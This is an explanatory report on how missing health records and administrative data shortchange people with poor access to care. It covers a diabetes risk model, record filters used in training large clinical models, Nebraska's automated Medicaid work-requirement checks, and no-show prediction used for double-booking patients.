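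A model's input is blank both when another clinic holds the diagnosis and when no doctor ever made one, so the model treats the two cases the same way. The reason for the blank matters more for interpreting the study, because someone whose insurance keeps changing may leave partial records at several clinics without putting off any care.

The comparison also assumes that patients' own reports are correct. Some people misremember a diagnosis or do not know its medical name, and drug use disorders appeared more often in participants' records than in their own reports. Someone who decided they were depressed without seeing a doctor would count as having a missing diagnosis. Still, Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same general pattern in connection with work by Emily Getzen and Qi Long: people with less access to care have less complete records.

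### From a missed visit to a missed case

To test a prediction model, Zink, Luan and Chen took the 52,046 participants with no type 2 diabetes on record when they filled in the survey. The label was whether the diagnosis appeared in the record within the next two years. The inputs came from the previous two years of the record and included diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, the number of procedures and medications, and demographic details. The better of the two kinds of model they tried was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight b and adds the weighted inputs into a score:

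z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The predicted odds of diabetes are e^z. For a diagnosis, x is 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it does not.

A bus driver with undiagnosed hypertension might keep putting off a check-up because she cannot get the morning off. Nobody measures her blood pressure, so the model's input for hypertension is 0. If the weight on hypertension were 0.7 (an invented figure), her score would be 0.7 too low, which would halve her predicted odds of diabetes. Without the visit she also has no glucose test or new prescription on record, which may lower the score further. Her score ends up below the cut-off, so a clinic that uses the model to decide whom to call will not call her.

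The study observed two parts of this chain, the missing diagnoses and the missed cases. The results at the model's cut-off were as follows.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Flagged, per 1,000 future diagnoses | 664 | 582 | 570 |
| Missed, per 1,000 future diagnoses | 336 | 418 | 430 |

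For every 1,000 people who were later diagnosed with diabetes, the model missed 82 more in the cost-constrained group and 94 more in the delayed-care group than in the standard-care group.

Age, as well as missing records, could explain the model's lower sensitivity for people who put off care. They were on average 13 years younger than people with standard care, and a diabetes model will usually give younger people lower scores even when their records are complete. The sensitivity figures do not adjust for age. However, 0.7% of the people in each low-access group were diagnosed within two years, compared with 0.6% of the standard-care group, so people who put off care were not at lower risk despite being younger.

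The gap is also much less certain than the paper suggests. A rate of 0.6% among 52,046 people means about 312 diagnoses, with roughly 140 in the standard-care group and 130 in the delayed-care group. The difference in sensitivity between those two groups comes to about 12 people. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of less than one percentage point either side of each sensitivity. By the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), the margin should be about 8 points either side, and the 9.4-point gap could then be anything from about −2 to 21 points. A real gap seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

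Undiagnosed diabetes probably makes the true gap larger. The label depends on a doctor's diagnosis, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as healthy, and the model is scored as correct when it doesn't flag them. The 57.0% covers only people in the delayed-care group who were eventually diagnosed. People who never see a doctor are unlikely to be in the sample at all, because All of Us recruits volunteers, many of them through the hospitals and clinics they already use.

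### Why the usual summary measure showed no clear gap

Developers often summarise a model's performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The diabetes model's overall AUC was 0.754. It was lower for both low-access groups, but not significantly.

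The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while sensitivity is the share of future patients who score above a cut-off. In an invented example, three people who will get diabetes score 15, 13 and 11, and three who will not score 8, 6 and 4. With a cut-off of 10, the model catches all three future patients. If everyone's record is missing a diagnosis worth 2 points, the future patients score 13, 11 and 9, and the others score 6, 4 and 2. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is still 1, but the model misses one of the three future patients.

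The published results are somewhat consistent with a general fall in scores, which should reduce both sensitivity and false alarms. Zink, Luan and Chen report a large drop in sensitivity and a modest rise in specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Younger age would lower scores in the same way, so this pattern isn't enough to identify the cause.

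The statistics may also explain part of the contrast. The 95% interval for the overall AUC, 0.726 to 0.783, is about as wide as one would expect with 312 cases, but the intervals for sensitivity are far too narrow for so few cases. With wider intervals, the sensitivity gap might not have been significant either.

Even so, the problem in the invented example is general. An auditor who compared only the AUC between groups would pass this model and any other whose scores were too low for everyone in one group. To catch the error, the auditor has to compare the groups' sensitivity at the cut-off the clinic will use, which requires enough cases in each group.

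### Asking patients what the record leaves out

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to give the model an extra input showing whether the person had standard care. This did not change the AUC but slightly raised sensitivity for the delayed-care group.

In the invented example, such an indicator would have solved the problem, because the model could have added 2 points to everyone in the group. Real records have gaps for only some people, and an indicator cannot show which members of the group have unrecorded hypertension. The model also learns from recorded diagnoses, so if many people who put off care have undiagnosed diabetes, the data will understate the group's risk and the model will be less likely to raise the group's scores.

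The other remedy was to add conditions that patients reported themselves. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, so the model flagged 112 more of every 1,000 people who were later diagnosed. The original model's sensitivity for people with standard care was 66.4%. The gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared, which is the study's best evidence that missing information, and not just age, had limited the model's performance.

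Some of the improvement may have come from patients reporting the disease the model was supposed to predict. According to the paper, the model received "all self-reported conditions", and the survey asked about type 2 diabetes. The researchers had excluded people with diabetes on record, but the sample may still have included people who knew they had the disease when their records didn't show it. A clinic would still benefit from learning that a patient has diabetes, but it would need only a questionnaire for that. Running the model again without the diabetes question would show how much of the improvement remains.

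Most clinics do not have patients' own reports in a form a model can use. Zink, Luan and Chen suggest looking for signs of poor access in data clinics already hold, such as doctors' notes and the pattern of past visits, or estimating the missing diagnoses statistically. Asking patients directly seems better where feasible, since a clinic can send questions by post or text message to people who have not come in, whose records are likely to be the thinnest.

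### Patients removed before training begins

The people in this study at least had records the model could use. Developers often remove patients with incomplete data before training a model, usually for a sensible reason.

Developers who use claims data usually require continuous enrolment, meaning that a person had the same insurance without a break for, say, a year before the prediction and a year after it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a month without claims means that the person was well or that the insurer was no longer paying. But the rule removes more people from groups whose cover is less stable. If 5% of one group and 20% of another lose their insurance each year, requiring three unbroken years will keep 0.95³ = 86% of the first group and 0.8³ = 51% of the second. Someone who dropped a marketplace plan when the enhanced subsidies ended in December 2025 will be missing from any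 dataset that requires the same cover through 2026.

Some databases are narrower from the start. MarketScan's commercial database, widely used by American health researchers, contains the claims of people with employer insurance and their families. Few part-time workers have a plan through their own job, so most could appear in such a database only through a relative's employer. Developers who train and test a model on separate parts of this data will not learn how the model performs for people with Medicaid or no insurance.

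Developers who use health records face a choice similar to the one in the cancer-data system, where Ratti and Graves found a preference for "high-quality" records. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, measured the effects of such preferences. They applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four collections of records covering about 12 million patients. Requiring records to span a minimum period substantially reduced the number of patients in all four collections. At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital system in Los Angeles, 38% of patients had records spanning at least two years and 18% had records spanning at least six.

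At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than White patients. The filters removed patients of unknown race at the highest rate, probably because people who come in only once or twice have few details of any kind in their records. The study measured race and ethnicity but not access to care, so it cannot show how many of the excluded patients had trouble getting care. Some were healthy, and others had a regular doctor elsewhere.

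That last possibility is why researchers filter patients. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* (2026) describes a model that finds patients whose records in one system capture most of their care. It attributes gaps in the records partly to patients using several unconnected providers and partly to unequal access to care. A filter removes both kinds of patient, but only those with several providers have a fuller history that a developer could recover by linking records.

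### Models trained on very large record collections

Epic, an American company that makes health-record software, has a database called Cosmos that combines de-identified records from 310 health systems and merges the files of patients who appear in more than one. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, used it to train a family of models called Comet. A Comet model takes a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as visits, diagnoses and prescriptions, and predicts the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. It repeats this to simulate many possible futures for the patient. If 12 of 60 simulated futures contain a heart attack, the estimated risk is 20%.

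Cosmos held records for more than 300 million patients, and Comet's developers kept 118 million. They required at least two successive face-to-face visits within two years, to remove people whose main doctor was outside the Cosmos network. The rule also removes an adult who sees a doctor once every three years because that is all she can afford. The developers excluded children too, so the drop in patients does not show how many adults the visit rule removed.

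Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that the records have gaps before, during and after the period they cover. They describe the American patients in Cosmos as largely representative of the census, which is a strength, but a database can match the country's mix of ages and races and still under-represent people who rarely see a doctor. Comet's predictions of how many visits a patient would have in the next year were well calibrated, so it should correctly predict few visits for someone who cannot get to a clinic. Like the risk score that predicted spending, these predictions estimate how much care patients will receive rather than how much they need.

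*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Epic model that draws on the records of 191 million patients, including 49 million under 18. Some of the model's tests depend on patients' access to care. The test for new asthma included only patients who had made at least two visits in the previous two years. It counted them as having asthma only if the diagnosis appeared at two outpatient visits or at one emergency, urgent-care or hospital visit. Someone who got the diagnosis at a single outpatient visit and could not afford to go back would count as not having asthma.

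A period with no recorded events is also ambiguous for this model. Deaths outside a health system may never be recorded, and when no death is on file, the developers fill the time after the last event with markers that each represent six months. The developers say these markers do not show whether the patient was still alive or still under observation.

Neither paper tests whether its model works as well for people who have trouble getting care. Waxler and colleagues left all subgroup analysis to future work. Nagarathnam and colleagues report results for children by age group, mostly as AUCs, and say that other subgroups still need checking before routine clinical use. Cosmos contains some data on patients' social circumstances, which Comet did not use. Epic could use these data to compare sensitivity between patients with and without social difficulties, but the comparison would include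 only patients who had come in and answered questions about their circumstances.

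## Nebraska's automated check for Medicaid work rules

Missing claims can distort predictions about people's health and can also cause them to lose their insurance. Since May 2026, Nebraska has required many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer, or that they are exempt, for example because they are seriously ill. The state first checks data it can already access, including claims. This spares most people any paperwork, but those whose work and illnesses leave few records have to show that they meet the requirement or are exempt. By the end of August, the state had refused or ended Medicaid for at least 1,090 people under the new rules, mostly because they had not supplied information it asked for.

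### What the law requires

The rules come from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law of July 2025. As KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* explains, they apply to adults who have Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act's expansion, and to people in similar but narrower programmes in Georgia and Wisconsin. The rules affect 42 states and the District of Columbia, according to ABC 17 News. All of them must have the rules in place by 1 January 2027, although the federal government has since let states delay enforcing them.

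People aged 19 to 64 can meet the requirement for a month with 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme, or a mix of these. They can also meet it by being enrolled in school at least half-time or by earning at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Grabenstein (2026) reports in *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* that seasonal workers may average their income over six months. The law exempts several groups, including pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 and under, people in drug or alcohol treatment and people who are "medically frail". A state that cannot verify that someone qualifies must tell them what is missing and give them 30 days to supply it.

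About 70,000 of Nebraska's roughly 346,000 Medicaid enrollees are in the expansion group, according to CBS News. The state began applying the work rules to new applicants on 1 May 2026, eight months early. It checks existing enrollees at renewal, starting with renewals due on 31 July. People who were due to renew in May or June do not face the check until 2027, according to the state health department's *Work Requirements* page.

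The test is much harder for applicants than for enrollees. An applicant must have worked enough in the month before applying, while an enrollee needs only one qualifying month since the last renewal, as Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* sets out. (Nebraska Appleseed is an advocacy group that opposes the rules.) Suppose someone with irregular work reaches 80 hours or $580 in 30% of months, and each month is independent of the others. As an applicant, this person has a 30% chance of qualifying through work. As an enrollee with a 12-month renewal period, the chance is

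1 − 0.7¹² = 98.6%

From 2027, renewals will come every six months, which lowers a person's chance of meeting the rule to 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%. The state must still find out that the person has met it.

### How the state matches people to records

In automatic, or *ex parte*, verification, a state checks a person's eligibility using data it can already access, without asking the person for documents. Nebraska owns its eligibility system, and Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs that the system lets staff enter a request and confirm that a member meets the work rules without contacting that person. The state already has members' income data, and anyone with an income of at least $580 in a month passes.

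States can also check quarterly wage records, Social Security data and the National Student Clearinghouse's college enrolment records. Nebraska's sources include Medicaid claims and data controlled by credit rating agencies, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*.

Wage records work best for people with steady jobs. Employers report wages by the quarter, but the rule applies by the month. A quarterly total of $1,740 or more means the worker earned at least $580 in at least one of the three months. A total of $1,500 doesn't show whether any month qualifies, because the worker could have earned $500 in each month, which is never enough, or $900 in one month and $300 in each of the others. Self-employed people and those paid in cash may not appear in these records at all.

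If the automated check finds no record of a person's work, the state can look for an exemption. It searches Medicaid claims for certain diagnosis codes to find people who are medically frail. Amy Behnke, who leads the Health Center Association of Nebraska, told Grabenstein that the state recognises nearly 300 reasons to consider someone frail. Gonshorowski said the state also looks for signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or a code for a wheelchair. He criticised other states' lists for including wrist splints or every diabetes code.

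This process is mostly fixed rules and data matching, not AI. The program compares a person's income with a threshold and looks up diagnoses in a list that officials wrote, whereas the diabetes model learned its weights from past patients. Gonshorowski describes no learned model in Nebraska's check. In November 2026, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, urged states to "maximize automated verification", meaning they should use reliable data they already have. An AI system could help with some of the work if it had the records to read. For instance, it could read photographed payslips or find an illness that appears in a doctor's notes but not in any claim.

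### Ill people with no recent claims

According to Behnke, the frailty search covers only the past 12 months and only the primary diagnosis (the main reason for the visit) on each claim. People who have not seen a doctor in that time may therefore have no proof of illness. Someone with diabetes who saw a doctor about a cough may have no proof either, because the claim could list the cough as the primary diagnosis.

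In an invented example, a woman in Omaha cleans houses for 100 hours a month and earns $1,200 in cash. She has diabetes and last saw a doctor 14 months ago. She easily meets the requirement, by hours and by income. But her clients report no wages, so her earnings don't appear in the wage records or the credit agencies' data. She is not a student, and her last visit is too old for the claims search to find. If she told the state about her cash income at her last renewal, the state might be able to use that figure. Otherwise she will get a letter and have 30 days to respond.

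If the letter goes to an old address, she will lose Medicaid and probably put off seeing a doctor even longer. When she applies again, the state will have no recent claims to search. She will also have to show that she worked enough in the month before she applied, whereas at a renewal she could have used any one month since the last one.

A recent visit for diabetes might not have exempted her, given Gonshorowski's emphasis on severity. He has a point, since exempting everyone with diabetes would exempt many people who can work, including many who already do. But a hospital stay or a wheelchair order takes more contact with the health system than a diagnosis does. Someone who needs a wheelchair but has no doctor to order it will look healthier in the claims than someone who already has a wheelchair.

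The search is least useful for new applicants, because Nebraska can find an illness in its own claims only if it was already paying for the patient's care.

In Ratti and Graves's terms, Medicaid is a conversion factor. Nebraska renews it automatically for people who have other factors on Ratti and Graves's list, such as a job with a payroll or a doctor nearby. Everyone else has to provide the information missing from the records. This exclusion results from using records of work and care to decide who gets help with access to care, and it can happen without a biased model or a poorly chosen label.

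Some exemptions avoid this problem because they depend on where a person lives. *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, lists three that Nebraska has activated. A plant closure pushed up unemployment in Dawson County, so one exemption applies automatically to anyone who has lived there since February 2026, whether or not they have seen a doctor recently. The others cover five counties hit by wildfires and eight hit by storms, tornadoes and flooding.

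### Results since May 2026

In late July 2026, Gonshorowski said the state could clear about 74% of people automatically, though the share varied by month. If that share held for all 70,000 people in the expansion group, about 18,000 would have to respond. He expected roughly 200 people to lose coverage on 1 August, when the state made its first removals.

The state released its first results in September. The table combines them with two proportions that a state spokesperson gave Fortune for *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

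| | New applicants | Existing enrollees |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or lost Medicaid through August | 557 | 533 |
| Share of these due to missing information or paperwork | 84% | 92% |
| Share who qualified or kept cover, according to the state | 86% | 93% |

The 533 people who lost coverage are more than twice as many as Gonshorowski predicted for 1 August. But the count runs through the end of August and may include a second month's renewals, so his estimate could have been about right.

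Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of the people who lost cover at renewal had failed "to provide requested information". The state did not establish that these people were out of work or well enough to work. Some may have been both and seen no point in replying, so not all of them were necessarily removed by mistake. Still, the figure shows that the state rarely removed people because it knew they did not qualify.

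The check relies heavily on income. In the same data, 97% of the 2,449 people who renewed by meeting the work requirement did so by having an income of at least $580 a month. The centre infers that many of them passed without paperwork, since income is among the easiest things for a state to look up. Of all the people who kept their cover, 61% were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. So the frailty rules protect many people, presumably including many whose claims clearly show their illness.

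The count of 557 applicants refused because of the work rules may be much too low. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", and the state has not said whether the new paperwork stopped some of them. If it stopped only one in ten, the count would rise to about 1,000.

Other people may never have applied. Behnke's association usually enrols about 15 people a month in Medicaid, but in May 2026 it enrolled none. She believes people assumed they no longer qualified or expected the process to be too much trouble. One month at one organisation is weak evidence, but a count of refusals leaves out anyone who was put off applying.

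Gonshorowski considers appeals the best sign of whether the state is making mistakes. There had been no appeals when he spoke, but the state had not yet removed anyone. As his interviewer pointed out, appeals will probably undercount the mistakes because some people who wrongly lose coverage will not appeal. Someone who failed to return a form within 30 days may also fail to file an appeal.

Fortune describes a case in which the rules seem to have delayed care. Eli McCreary of Omaha, who was 64, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and he had been in a drug treatment programme until March. A hospital then told him he no longer had Medicaid and would have to pay for his appointments himself. He cancelled a scan and other tests, and could not see a visiting doctor for another month. According to Nebraska Appleseed, the lapse delayed his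 care by more than two months in all, and his insurer resolved it only because he had turned 65. On these facts, he appears to have qualified for at least one exemption. Neither Fortune nor Nebraska Appleseed explains why the state's check did not find it.

### How losses depend on the share cleared automatically

If a state clears a share a of its enrollees automatically, and a share q of the rest lose cover, the total share who lose it is

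L = (1 − a) × q

In Nebraska, the automated check cleared about 74% of the people it covered (a), and about 7% lost their cover (L), so about 27% of those who had to respond lost it (q). This is an estimate, because the 74% dates from before the first removals.

Tradeoffs reports that many states use older computer systems that have difficulty tracking gig workers or finding illnesses in claims. A state with such a system might clear only half its enrollees. If the same share of uncleared enrollees lost coverage as in Nebraska, 13.5% of all the state's enrollees would lose it, nearly twice Nebraska's rate, even if their work and health were the same.

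Better matching will not reduce losses proportionally, though, because it first clears people with steady wages and frequent claims. Those who remain have irregular work, sparse records or no qualifying activity, so q may rise as a rises.

Small losses can also add up over successive renewals. If 7% of enrollees lost cover at each renewal and none came back, 1 − 0.93⁴ = 25% would have lost it after four renewals. From 2027, four renewals will take two years. Some people will return, so the true figure should be lower, but these accumulating losses help explain why forecasts are so much higher than the first results. The consultancy Manatt Health estimates that up to 30,000 Nebraskans could lose Medicaid by 2028, according to Tradeoffs.

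The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects that national Medicaid enrolment will be 3 to 7 million lower in 2028, according to ABC 17 News. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of federal laws for Congress, expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost cover between July and December. Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that 97% of the target group, adults aged 30 to 49, already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it took effect. The policy could therefore have changed the behaviour of at most 3% of them. They found no meaningful increase in employment.

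The 97% figure is for everyone subject to the rule, not for the 18,000 who lost cover. People who did not comply were presumably more likely to lose it, so fewer than 97% of the removals may have been mistakes. But losses on this scale are hard to explain unless many people qualified and failed to prove it. About a third of those subject to the rule had heard nothing about it, and more than 44% were unsure whether it applied to them.

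Arkansas also used automatic checks, as did New Hampshire, which tried its own work rule a year later. According to an Urban Institute report that Grabenstein cites, the two states cleared about half to two thirds of enrollees from data they already held. Of those who had to report their activities, the states judged between 72% and 82% non-compliant in the first month.

Nebraska's early results look much better than Arkansas's. Nebraska clears a larger share of people automatically, and by the estimate above only about 27% of the rest lost cover. Part of the difference comes from the rules, since Arkansas counted people as non-compliant in a particular month, while a Nebraskan can pass by complying in any one month since the last renewal. Arkansas's monthly figures also measure non-compliance rather than loss of insurance. Still, Nebraska's results so far don't contradict the main finding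 from Arkansas, that people lose cover mostly when they have to respond.

Arkansas was more cautious with its 2026 programme. The state planned to start checking in July 2026 but remove nobody until federal law required it, according to *Nebraska’s Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* by Families USA, a group that opposes the rules.

### Work, savings and paperwork

Supporters argue that the rules encourage people to work, which could raise their incomes and eventually get them better insurance. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, called the policy "a hand up, not a handout", as Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* reports. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said it was "common sense" to expect able-bodied young men to work or volunteer for 20 hours a week, according to Good Morning America.

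Gonshorowski makes a more practical argument. The check gives Nebraska a new source of data about who is out of work, and his department is arranging with the state's Department of Labor to refer those people to job programmes. The referrals would be a real benefit, and they fit the capability approach, since Ratti and Graves include a job among the things access depends on. But the state could make the same referrals without ending anyone's Medicaid. A person whose illness is under control may also find it easier to work than one who has just lost treatment.

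The evidence that work rules increase employment is weak. Employment did not rise meaningfully in Arkansas under such rules, and about two thirds of Nebraska's non-elderly, non-disabled adults on Medicaid already work or attend school, according to KFF figures cited by Good Morning America.

Savings are a stronger argument for people whose priority is reducing federal spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the rules will save the federal government $326 billion over ten years. Those savings come from lower Medicaid enrollment. The amount is the same whether someone leaves for a better job or loses coverage after missing a letter, so the estimate cannot show that the rules remove the right people. States also have costs. Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out the law's Medicaid changes, including the work rules, according to Fortune.

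Automation is supporters' best answer to complaints about paperwork. Most Nebraskans in the expansion group should not have to send anything in, and the state says its staff review each removal several times. Dan Brillman, the CMS official in charge of Medicaid, said that if data show someone qualifies, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

Critics generally agree that more automation is better, but they doubt that databases include everyone who works. Lee, a 28-year-old whom Nebraska Appleseed interviewed, works full-time in the food industry without health benefits. His income changes from week to week, and he worries about earning too little for the work rule or too much for Medicaid. For a single person in 2026, the minimum is $580 a month and the maximum is about $22,000 a year. Lee would probably pass an income check, since his employer should be reporting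 his wages. Someone who drives for several apps or cleans for cash might not pass, even after working more hours than Lee.

The people the databases miss also depend on help that has been hard to get. A Tradeoffs producer who tested the state's helpline called several times before reaching anyone, waited about 30 minutes, was cut off once and had trouble with the Spanish-language line. Behnke said some people filled in a form online and then received the same form by mail, which left them unsure whether they had to fill it in again.

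Automatic clearance helps people less when they don't know they have it, because they may still change their care in response to the work rules. According to Nebraska Appleseed, a state employee wrongly told a legally blind mother in Lincoln that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She considered having doctors remove the port through which she receives daily treatment. After more than an hour on the phone, with her lawyer's help, she learned that she was not in the expansion group, so the rules did not apply to her. The state did not show her category on its website or in its letters.

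### Self-declaration and proof of frailty

Under self-declaration, a person reports that they work or qualify for an exemption, and the state accepts this without documents. This could help people with few records, much as patients' own reports improved the diabetes model. The cleaner in the example could declare her hours even though no database contains them. But some people may make false claims, which worries politicians who see the rules as a way to reduce fraud.

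Nebraska accepted self-declaration when it launched the rules. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of the 43 affected jurisdictions planned to do the same, nine were considering it and five did not want to. Georgetown CCF argued in May that CMS would break the law if it required states to verify what people declared.

In June 2026, CMS issued an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Under the rule, people count as medically frail only if they have a condition that "significantly impairs" their ability to meet the work requirement. During 2027, they can simply tell their state that they are too ill. From 2028 they will have to prove it, probably with a doctor's note, according to Tradeoffs. A diagnosis code alone may not be enough, and at the end of July Gonshorowski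 was still waiting to hear whether Nebraska's code search would meet the new standard.

Requiring a doctor's note would make the problem with the frailty search worse. Someone with no recent claims can currently describe their illness on a form, but under the 2028 standard, an uninsured applicant might have to pay for a doctor's appointment to qualify for Medicaid. More than two dozen Democratic-led states sued to block the rule, and the case was still in court at the end of July 2026.

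Self-declaration also works only if people respond. Nebraska accepted people's own word, but 92% of the coverage losses at renewal occurred because people had not supplied information. Even if a form is easy to fill in, people have to receive it, realise that it matters and send it back.

On 13 November 2026, CMS offered states more time to enforce Medicaid work rules. States must still check whether people meet the rules from 1 January, but until 30 June 2027 they may choose not to refuse or remove anyone solely for failing to meet them. Many people who would have lost cover because they could not navigate the process can therefore keep it for now, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). A week later, Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* that California and Connecticut were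 among four states planning to use the delay. States have until 11 December to decide, according to Galewitz's *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (2026).

A state that delays could use the time to test its databases. It could call or visit a random sample of the people it failed to clear and find out how many were working or ill. Nebraska has published no such figure, so nobody can tell how many of its removals were mistakes. The rules may not last, because Democrats won majorities in Congress in November and plan to repeal the Medicaid changes in January, though President Trump could veto the repeal.

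## Predicting missed appointments and double-booking patients

A patient with insurance still has to get to the appointment. Many clinics use software to predict which patients will miss theirs. Staff can then book a second patient into the same slot, but if both come, one waits or the doctor hurries. They can instead contact the patient and offer a reminder, a ride or a video visit. In a simulation based on one clinic's data, double-booking made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. Most trials of reminders have found that they reduce missed appointments, though often by only a few percentage points.

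### What goes into the score

A no-show model is trained on past appointments, each labelled by whether the patient came. Medical Economics (2025) describes a model whose strongest predictor was the number of days between booking and visit, with delays of over 60 days strongly linked to missed visits. The model also used age, past absences, distance from the clinic and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence* reports that at family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, the odds of a no-show were 64% higher for Medicaid patients and 32% higher for uninsured patients than for commercially insured ones.

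Some of these inputs are really facts about the clinic. *Nudging New York*, a study of community health centres, found that the strongest predictor of missed appointments was whether the patient had an assigned provider with a regular list of patients. Booking delay was the next strongest, and a clinic could change both.

Past absences are harder to interpret. Suppose a supermarket cashier learns her shifts a week ahead but has to book doctor's visits two months ahead. She misses two of her four appointments, one because of a shift and one because she couldn't borrow a car. Her record shows a 50% absence rate but not the reasons, so the model treats missing appointments as a trait of hers. The prediction may well be accurate, but if she moves to a job with fixed hours, her risk score will stay high until she has attended enough visits to lower it.

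Many patients with a high predicted risk of missing an appointment still attend. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites a large American health system that scores every appointment at booking and again each night for a week beforehand. The model's AUC in use was 0.646 on days with normal weather, so a patient who misses an appointment has only about a 65% chance of having a higher risk score than one who attends.

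### Two slots and three patients

In an invented example, a doctor has two half-hour slots, at 9:00 and 9:30. Ana, who has a car and an office job, has a 90% chance of coming. Ben and Cara work changing shifts and rely on others for lifts, and each has a 50% chance. If the clinic books only Ana and Ben, it can expect to see 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 patients. If it also books Cara, it can expect to see 1.9.

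The table compares three ways to fit them in. It assumes that the three chances are independent, every visit takes 30 minutes and patients arrive on time. When two patients share a slot, their order is random, and anyone still waiting from 9:00 goes before the 9:30 patient. The waits are averages for patients who come.

| Booking | Doctor's idle time | Doctor's overtime | Ana's wait | Ben's wait | Cara's wait |
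|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 9:00, Ben and Cara at 9:30 | 10.5 min | 7.5 min | 0 min | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |
| Ben at 9:00, Ana and Cara at 9:30 | 16.5 min | 13.5 min | 7.5 min | 0 min | 13.5 min |
| Ben and Cara at 9:00, Ana at 9:30 | 9.75 min | 6.75 min | 7.5 min | 7.5 min | 7.5 min |

With the first booking, if Ben comes, there is a 50% chance that Cara comes too. If they both come, there is a 50% chance that Ben is the one who waits. His average wait is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 minutes, but he waits either 30 minutes or not at all. If the doctor refuses to run late, Ben and Cara get 15 minutes each.

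Scheduling software typically minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. If every minute has equal weight and each wait is multiplied by the patient's chance of coming, the total is 25.5 minutes for the first booking, 43.5 for the second and 30.75 for the third, so the software will choose the first, in which Ana never waits. The same happens in larger schedules. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain that a clinic runs most efficiently when the patients least likely to come share a slot or take the one just after it, where waits are longest.

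A scheduling program from March 2026 has the same tendency. In *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Amalina and An trained it in simulation to give each patient a slot alone, double-book them or reject the request. One of its three objectives rewards slots with an expected attendance close to one. A slot shared by Ben and Cara would earn the full reward of 1, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A slot shared by Ana and Cara would earn only 0.6, because their expected attendance is 1.4. The other two objectives reward slots that exactly one patient attends and penalise those where both patients turn up. None of the three takes into account which patients end up sharing, and the simulation leaves out waiting times.

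### The waiting gap and a fairer objective

The main study of who bears these waits, *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021), used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. It estimated the 30% gap for standard scheduling methods, which combine individual no-show predictions with the usual weighted sum.

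They proposed changing what the scheduler minimises. The usual cost of a schedule is

cost = a × (waiting time of all patients) + b × (idle time) + c × (overtime)

where a, b and c are weights the clinic chooses. In the new version, the first term counts only the waiting time of the racial group that the scheduler expects to wait longest. The predictions stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues report how this and three other remedies performed, with schedule quality measured by the usual cost.

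| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | 0% | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

Removing inputs such as postcode and employment status left a 10% racial gap in waiting times, because past absences still correlate with race. Changing the scheduling objective worked better because the clinic could keep its accurate predictions and distribute the waits differently.

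Equalizing waits does not always shorten them, though. In the invented example, the group that waits longest waits 7.5 minutes on average under all three bookings, so the third scores best on the new objective because it has the least idle time and overtime. Ana would wait as long as Ben and Cara, whose waits would be no shorter than before. In the clinic's data, schedule quality fell by only 1%, which suggests that total waiting did not rise much.

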